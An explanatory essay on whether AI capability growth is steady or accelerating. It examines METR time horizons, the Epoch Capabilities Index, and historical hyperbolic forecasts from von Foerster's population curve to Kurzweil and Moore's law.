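# Can Machine Progress Be Extrapolated as Accelerating? The Arguments and Their Assumptions

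## What does it mean to say that machine progress is steady or accelerating?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that once needed a person, such as writing, programming and reasoning. Forecasters often measure how good successive AI systems were, draw a line through the measurements and extend it into the future. Some extend the line at its past pace, while others bend it upwards, either because they think progress has already sped up or because AI systems now help to build their successors. Steady and accelerating forecasts are similar for the first year or so, but later differ by enormous factors.

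Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text, code and commands to other software. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside such a model until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power used to train and run the model. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, such as the design of the model and the rule for adjusting its numbers. Data are the texts, images and worked problems the model learns from. Better algorithms can substitute for compute, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that halves the compute needed therefore doubles the efficiency. Researchers call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

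### Growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, so every doubling takes equally long. It grows superexponentially when the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

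Suppose that the longest tasks an AI system can complete take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every 7 months. Ten doublings take 70 months and bring the length to 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before it, the first three take 7, 6.3 and 5.67 months, and all ten take about 46 months. The first n doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, infinitely many doublings would be complete by month 70, when steady progress would have produced only ten.

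| Doublings | Task length, starting from 1 hour | Month reached, every doubling 7 months | Month reached, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 35 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 70 | 45.6 |
| 20 | about 520 working years | 140 | 61.5 |
| 40 | about 550 million working years | 280 | 69.0 |

Nobody has a task of 550 million working years to give a machine, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing anything real before the date when it reaches infinity. It could still describe the earlier years well.

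Some superexponential curves never predict an infinite task length. If successive doublings took 7 months, 7/2 months, 7/3 months and so on, the first ten would take about 20.5 months, much less than in the table. But the sum of those times grows without bound, so the task length stays finite on every date. Whether a forecast reaches infinity on some date therefore depends on exactly how the doubling times shrink, which a handful of measurements will rarely be enough to determine.

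The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the level of capability or to its growth rate. On the steady curve in the table, the first doubling adds one hour and the tenth adds 512, so the number of hours gained per month rises while the percentage growth rate stays the same. It is clearer to call exponential growth steady and to reserve "accelerating" for a rising growth rate.

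An error in the rate of progress can also shift a forecast much more than an error of the same proportion in the current level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model that could do software tasks of about 39 minutes. With a doubling every 218 days, AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would slip by 0.6 years if 39 minutes were twice the true figure, and by 4.8 years if the true doubling time were twice as long.

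### Two ways to put capability on a scale

That figure of 39 minutes is a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues work mostly at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they built the measure in three steps. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, ranging from one-second choices to projects of 30 hours. They then timed skilled professionals on most of them, in more than 800 attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task (for 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates). Finally they ran each AI system about eight times per task and fitted a curve to the results:

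probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now reports results on version 1.1 of the measure, which uses the same method with more tasks.

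How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real issues from their own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI systems performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An "hour-long task" here means one that takes an hour for a skilled person new to the project.

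The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, derives it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is of little use for a long trend, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks together. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings, and fitted one equation to all of them:

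score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how closely the benchmark's tasks cluster around that difficulty. Estimating all three together can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used.

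Many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well, since one can add a constant to every C and D, or multiply them all by a constant and divide every α by the same constant. Ho and colleagues chose one set by giving WinoGrande, an easy language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch publishes the index with a different zero and unit to make it easier to read.

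Giving each model a single overall score is a simplification, but that score predicts most benchmark results fairly well. The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

### The same progress on different scales

Ho and colleagues fed no dates into their equation, and the capability of the best models nevertheless rose in roughly a straight line over time. Time horizons over the same years grew exponentially. The two results do not conflict. For models with both measurements, the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon closely, and the fitted relation is

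time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Each added unit of C multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so the same progress looks linear on the index and exponential when measured by the time horizon.

This matters when an author treats one scale as capability itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a doubling of time horizon every seven months as AI becoming "over three times more capable each year". It extends the trend to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, though it notes that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. On the relation above, a 5,000-fold gain in time horizon over GPT-4 is equivalent to a gain of about 2.3 units of C, a little more than twice the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The phrase "5,000 times as capable" is meaningful for task length but not for the index, because the index's zero is arbitrary.

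Capability has no natural scale in the way that distance has metres, and the inputs to progress do not supply one. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. Ho and colleagues find that their index rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training compute, so exponential growth in compute appears as linear growth on the index and exponential growth in task length.

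A system could have an infinite time horizon and still be limited in what it can do. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a system that succeeded at least half the time on every task that human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% time horizon by definition. If anyone ever builds such a system, the time horizon will have reached infinity on that date, so its long-run trend will have been faster than exponential.

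Some findings stay the same when the scale changes, including the order of the models. Because the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are linearly related, a lasting change of slope in one should also appear in the other. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and they note that this choice changes the size of individual estimates but not the product of estimates used in their test for self-sustaining acceleration. A claim of acceleration is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and whether the amount gained or the percentage gained is rising.

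### Three claims under one word

People who call AI progress accelerating may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

The most modest claim is that progress has sped up. This describes past measurements, and a single event can make it true. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line drawn through their index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, which they attribute to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method of that kind can raise the growth rate once and leave it at the higher level, or raise it only temporarily. Kwa and colleagues raise the possibility of a temporary boost from the recent training of models to act in many steps, because the easiest gains from that training may run out.

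A bolder claim is that progress will keep accelerating because its outside inputs, such as computing power, researchers and money, will grow faster. Continued growth at the same rate would not be enough. If training compute doubles every year and each doubling adds the same amount to the index, the index rises steadily. It accelerates only if the doublings come closer together or something else adds to their effect.

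The boldest claim is that progress will speed up through its own feedback. In a feedback loop, a system's output today is used to improve the system tomorrow. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably have some such loop. What they call self-sustaining acceleration also requires the growth rate to keep rising while human labour, computing power and the other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether that happens depends on how strong the feedback is.

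Public argument tends to blur this distinction by using the label "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In a note on the paper, researchers at METR observe that some people apply the term to any feedback from models to better models, others only to feedback strong enough for superexponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development. Development can be fully autonomous without accelerating, since an AI system that did all of its own research might still advance more and more slowly if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

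Outside inputs and feedback overlap somewhat, because better systems earn revenue that buys compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, economic loop and expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

### What an extrapolation assumes

Extending a trend line assumes that the measure will stay stable. METR (2026) reported in March that its time horizon estimates had become more sensitive to choices of analysis as models solved most of the available tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Because such a correction is uneven, it changes the slope of the trend as well as its level, which directly affects any claim of acceleration. The full trend also combines old and new measurements, because METR (2026) did not re-estimate the models from before 2023 when it introduced version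 1.1 of the measure.

Extrapolating a trend in capability over time also assumes that the inputs will keep growing as they did. The trend doesn't include compute, staff or money as variables, but all three were rising quickly over the period it covers. Ho and colleagues call their own projection naive for this reason, and say that slower growth in training compute is one thing that could make it wrong.

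Extrapolation also assumes that progress won't reach a limit within the forecast period. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential, and Kwa and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from their data when, or whether, progress will plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the apparent exponential as the product of two separate technologies. In this account, the underlying language models improved until further scaling became too expensive, and then adding reasoning produced a new burst of gains. The paper shows that this model is also qualitatively consistent with METR's data. Under the model, exponential progress ends unless there is another breakthrough.

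A forecast that feedback will accelerate progress also assumes that the strength of the feedback loop is known. METR's researchers consider the most uncertain link to be how much a gain in model capability speeds up algorithmic progress. The loop's strength may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it does well until the remaining parts limit the overall pace.

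Even if all of this is granted, extrapolation works only for tasks that already show a trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that it is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. For tasks at which current systems fail almost completely, he argues that it underestimates progress, because a straight line through scores near zero can put success decades or centuries away, while benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines. He would instead reason from the intrinsic difficulty of such tasks, using the computing power and experience of the human brain as a guide to what a machine would need.

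## How did earlier extrapolations of ever-faster progress turn out?

The best-known forecast from a hyperbolic curve was about human population rather than machines, and its date has now passed. In November 1960, *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Others have since applied similar reasoning to the economy, computers and machine intelligence.

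### A hyperbola fitted to world population

Exponential growth requires no interaction between the members of a population. If two groups each grow by 1% a year, so does their union, as Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this left out what people do together. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

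dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here t is the date and T is the date on which N becomes infinite. Fitting the curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia gave T = 2026.87 (plus or minus 5.5 years), k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

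Since k is almost exactly 1, the population doubles whenever the time remaining until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares the formula with milestones from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The 1974 milestone comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

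| Year | Actual population | Population from the formula | Yearly growth from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 1 billion | 0.85 billion | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.5% |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion | 20% |

For about thirty years after its publication, the formula slightly underestimated the world population. Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in his bibliography, *Papers on World Population*. The formula's figure passed the actual population in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), though Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still above the formula's figure in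 1994.

The growth rate had started falling long before that. Our World in Data puts its peak at 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula implied only about 1.5%. The actual population therefore moved ahead of the formula's prediction, and the gap took three decades to close. By 2023 actual growth was 0.9% a year, while the formula implied about 26%. Someone who compared only the totals would have kept thinking the hyperbola fit for a generation after growth had stopped accelerating.

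Population growth slowed because people began having fewer children. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the population boom came from more children surviving, thanks to sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease, and not from more births. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. In von Foerster's loop, more people led to more cooperation, which improved survival and so added still more people. The link between better survival and population growth weakened as societies became healthier and richer.

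Our World in Data says that demographers had predicted the slowdown. Its timing was harder to foresee. Demographer Peter McDonald, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), considers fertility difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead. Some critics of the paper wrote to *Science* at the time, calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". They were right about 2026, but SciTechDaily reports that the formula predicted population better than most experts did for decades.

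### The same shape in economic output

Roodman fitted a related curve to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His version includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that could have delayed an invention by centuries. Leaving aside the shocks and a term for depreciation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 32% less time than the last. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the model gives a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite.

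That tiny probability holds only if the model is right. Roodman observes that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. It also fits poorly with the record of the leading economies, since output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. He suggests taking the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or it could collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on.

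The demographic transition may explain why growth accelerated for so long and then became steady. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* starts from the view that new ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth needs a growing number of people looking for them. If extra output also leads to extra people, the number of people looking for ideas can grow superexponentially, and so can the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes a similar argument. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output allowed more people to live, but this stopped being true once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore the link if extra output bought extra machine workers that could do research.

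### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician Irving John Good predicted accelerating machine progress without extrapolating from a curve. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

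Good's premises support the claim that machines would take over the design of machines. They don't establish how quickly the improvements would follow one another, because he didn't specify how much better each design would be or how much harder the next one would be to find. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that counts more against his timing than against his argument about what would follow from such a machine.

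In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, imagined a research community of machines, as capable as people, working to increase their own speed. If they double it in four years, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes one, so their speed approaches infinity after eight years, at what he called the "infinity point". The calculation assumes that doubling the machines' thinking speed doubles the pace of research, and that later doublings take no more thought than the first. The first assumption would fail if research depended on experiments that faster thinking can't speed up, and the second would fail if the problems became harder.

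Solomonoff's doubling times shrink exactly as they do in a population hyperbola with k = 1, but no series of measurements supported them. His sequence began only once the machines existed, and the dates for that ranged widely, from 1991 to 2045 for self-improving AI and from roughly 2022 to 2076 for general intelligence. Ranges like these are hard to prove wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, applies shrinking doubling times to AI that already exists.

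In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge combined a steady trend with an accelerating one. Computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

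Vinge then argued that progress would be much faster once greater intelligence drove it, and that even more intelligent entities would follow on an even shorter time scale. This second step repeated Good's argument, and no measured trend supported it. The first step also has a weakness, because a hardware trend gives a date for intelligence only if we know how much hardware intelligence requires and assume that the software will be ready. Vinge was right about the early end of his window, and the late end is still four years off.

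### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned these separate arguments into a general law in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that evolutionary processes, including both biology and technology, use the results of one stage to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up its development. He concluded that the growth rate rises along with the level of technology.

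Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that a new one then takes over. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy across the twentieth century, through five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

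If the doubling time shrinks by a fixed proportion per decade, the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve keeps getting steeper but never reaches infinity on a finite date, as Roodman notes of a similar model by the economist Ronald Lee. So the "singularity" that Kurzweil later placed in 2045 is a judgement about when machine intelligence will transform human life, not the date when a formula like von Foerster's reaches infinity.

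Kurzweil's doubling times did not keep shrinking in later data. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, examined 470 models of graphics processor released between 2006 and 2021. It found that calculations per second per dollar on these chips, which run most AI, doubled about every two and a half years. The comparison is not quite fair to Kurzweil, since it covers one type of chip and leaves out gains from the less precise arithmetic that AI can use. But growth would have been much faster if the doubling time had started at one year and kept shrinking.

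In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that writers had stretched an observation about the number of components on a chip to cover processor performance, the price of computing and even social change. He also argued that the popular versions of the law, such as a doubling every 18 months, did not match the historical record. Kurzweil replied that Tuomi was disputing the length of the doubling time, and that Tuomi's own figures still showed exponential growth.

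The reply is a fair defence of exponential growth but a weaker defence of Kurzweil's law, which requires the doubling time to have shortened. If we can't tell whether a quantity doubles every 12, 18 or 24 months, or if the answer depends on the quantity chosen, we can't show that the doubling time has fallen from 24 months to 12.

The physicist Theodore Modis made a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). Growth in nature, he argued, follows an S-curve, which looks exponential in its early part and flattens as it nears a limit. The mathematics bears him out on the resemblance. In the standard S-curve, which Yakovenko uses as a starting point, the growth rate is

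r × (1 − N/L)

where L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. When N has reached 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Ordinary measurement error can hide a change of that size.

Yakovenko then changes the minus sign to a plus, because population before 1700 grew faster than an exponential. The curve now runs away to infinity, and L is the level at which the growth rate has doubled. At 1% of L, the runaway curve is growing 1% faster than an exponential and the S-curve 1% slower. Early data may therefore not be enough to tell the three curves apart, and Modis's objection weakens confidence in an early ceiling as much as confidence in endless growth.

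Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and relies on each one having a successor. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and each raises the ceiling a thousandfold. The overall trend is then exponential, doubling about once a year. The doubling time shortens only if successors arrive closer together or bring larger gains. Five technologies in a century are little evidence of whether the intervals are shrinking, and they don't guarantee a sixth.

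### What Moore's law did and did not predict

Much of this rests on a steady trend that Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, identified in 1965 from a small set of data. The number of components on the most economical chip had doubled roughly every year. He projected that this pace would continue for ten years, taking the count from about 60 to 65,000, and by 1975 the industry had come close. He then lengthened the expected doubling time to two years, so the exponential trend slowed early on.

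Transistor counts kept doubling at the slower pace for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. Part of the gain comes from the H100's area, which is nearly seventy times as large. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years, which is still exponential growth over half a century. Chipmakers had to keep increasing their research effort to sustain it.

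Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, also rose as transistors shrank. Smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could pack in more and switch them faster without the chip overheating. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could not lower voltages much further without the transistors leaking current, and higher speeds produced too much heat. Intel's 1971 processor ran at 0.74 megahertz and its fastest Pentium 4, in 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a doubling about every 2.7 years. Twenty more years at that pace would have led to more than 600 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors in 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz.

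Transistor counts kept rising. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip, and graphics processors went much further, with thousands of simple units working in parallel. Software that performs steps one after another gained little from the change, but neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, gained a great deal because training them consists largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. Before 2004, transistor counts, clock speeds and the speed of most software were all increasing. Afterwards, whether computers were getting faster depended on the software, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

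### Forecasts that were too cautious

Several forecasters who extended a steady trend in AI did well. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated from the improvement of chess programs that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That trend relates loss to compute, so the forecast did not require guessing how fast compute would grow. The predicted loss is also a poor guide to which tasks the finished model can do.

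Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. When Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later. AlphaGo used a different method from the Go programs of the 1990s, learning from human games and then from playing against itself. Those earlier programs were so weak that their rate of improvement was a poor guide to how well the new method would work.

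Professional forecasters made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual figure was 50%. This fits Erdil's warning about tasks at which current systems almost completely fail, and shows that an extrapolation can be far too low even over a single year.

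Forecasts of acceleration sometimes beat cautious ones, as von Foerster's did until about 1993, but each time only for a limited period, and a curve gentler than a hyperbola could have fitted the same range.

### Choosing a curve

A curve can fit the population data well and still be a poor guide to the future. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried three dates for when the population would become infinite: 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date required a slightly different value of k (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14), and Yakovenko judges all three values consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data. The data could hardly distinguish between these curves, although their dates span twenty years.

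A single curve can also hide a change of mechanism. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that their formula had been reliable for centuries, since Elizabeth I could have used the evidence of her day to predict the date of infinite population to within 110 years. Yakovenko's newer data suggest instead that population followed a mildly superexponential curve until about 1700, which would have reached infinity in the year 3130. It then switched to a much steeper hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. An Elizabethan with his data and formula would have been wrong by more than a thousand years, because that change had not happened yet.

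Replacing the failed curve with one that fits better does not solve the problem. Yakovenko rounds off the hyperbola to match the slowdown after 2000, and his new formula has the population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. United Nations demographers, who model births and deaths, expect a peak of about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. His formula matches the past closely, but in it the decline must mirror the rise, and nothing about human fertility requires that. Economic history can also be extrapolated in very different ways. Roodman's hyperbola reaches infinity around 2047. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Roodman reviews, describes much the same history as a series of exponential phases, and suggests that output in the next one will double within days. A conventional forecast has the world economy's growth settling at 2.5% a year or less.

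When several curves fit the past, we need evidence about the process that produces the growth to choose between them. For a hyperbola, we need to check whether each round of the feedback loop still strengthens the next. In 1960, the relevant evidence was in birth and death rates, which demographers were studying. The change would not be visible in the population total for another thirty years.

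## Do public measurements show steady or accelerating progress?

Public measurements show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but they don't show whether it has kept speeding up since then, which a forecast of continuing acceleration depends on. The evidence comes mainly from three series: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a record OpenAI published in November 2026 of how well its models predict text.

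### METR's time horizons

METR released version 1.1 of its measure in January 2026. METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR then fitted an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models by release date. The doubling time depends heavily on the trend's starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
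|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals. A single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same pattern of falling doubling times, even without continuing acceleration, because the periods overlap and a later starting year leaves out more of the slow period.

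The change of tasks also made the trend steeper by lowering the early points and raising the late ones. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. On the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days, so the speed-up could have been chance. The interval on the new tasks excludes that figure. METR considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

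The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 matters less. It concerned regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The largest correction lowered a horizon by 20%. If the newest horizon fell by that much and one from two years earlier stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93.

A bigger problem is that the test is becoming too easy for the latest models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the other times. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures for estimating an upper limit. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a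 statistical artefact. The ends of that interval are nearly four doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress at the fast rate in the table or two years at the slow one.

In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In August it still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The chart is therefore little use for detecting a change of pace after spring 2026. Even before that, it was better suited to long periods than short ones. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously more capable. One of the measure's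 main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate its precision.

Horizons at 80% success are shorter than those at 50%, so they reach the ceiling later, and they haven't grown at the same rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours for 50% success and 1 hour for 80%. That ratio of about 14 is far above the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%.

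Todd also set a test for Mythos Preview, writing that an 80% horizon of six hours would amount to six months of progress in two months. METR estimated three hours, according to the futurist Ramez Naam. That was half of Todd's projection but three times the figure for a model released two months earlier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has no comparable gap in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting that October.

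Epoch AI later analyzed reasoning models separately from other models. In its data to 1 September 2026, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. For comparison, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

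The change is dated to April 2024, before the models that caused it came out in September, largely because of how the lines are drawn. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line, so there was a jump as well as a change of slope. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in about February 2024. Fitting the same scores with a single connected line that bends once therefore tends to put the bend some months before the reasoning models came out.

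Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5. This is weak evidence because most of these scores have uncertainty intervals several points wide, but something besides reasoning may also have been improving faster in 2024.

Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, compared with METR's 89 days since 2024. Both series show that progress became faster, but their current rates differ. The shared speedup is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because a flaw in both series, such as a heavy reliance on coding and mathematics, could make them speed up together.

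### One bend or a continuing curve?

If progress changed pace only once, its slope should have stayed constant since then, but if it is still accelerating, the slope should be steeper later in that period than earlier.

On the ECI, the best reasoning score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the slope had been rising steadily since 2023, fast enough to average 6 points a year for the older models and 14 for the newer ones, it would have been about 12 points a year in the first period and 17 in the second. The actual figures look much more like a one-time increase in the slope.

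That result depends on which model we start from. The full o1 model came out three months after o1-mini and scored 6 points higher. If we start from o1 instead, the slope is 11.5 points a year up to GPT-5 and 14.9 afterwards, which is closer to the steadily rising slope. The scores also have measurement error. Epoch's 90% intervals on o1-mini and Fable 5 alone are wide enough that the slope could be anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year before GPT-5 and from 11 to 19 after it.

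Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question more systematically, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve only to the scores up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next score and repeated the test. This guards against favoring a curve that fits past scores closely but predicts later ones badly.

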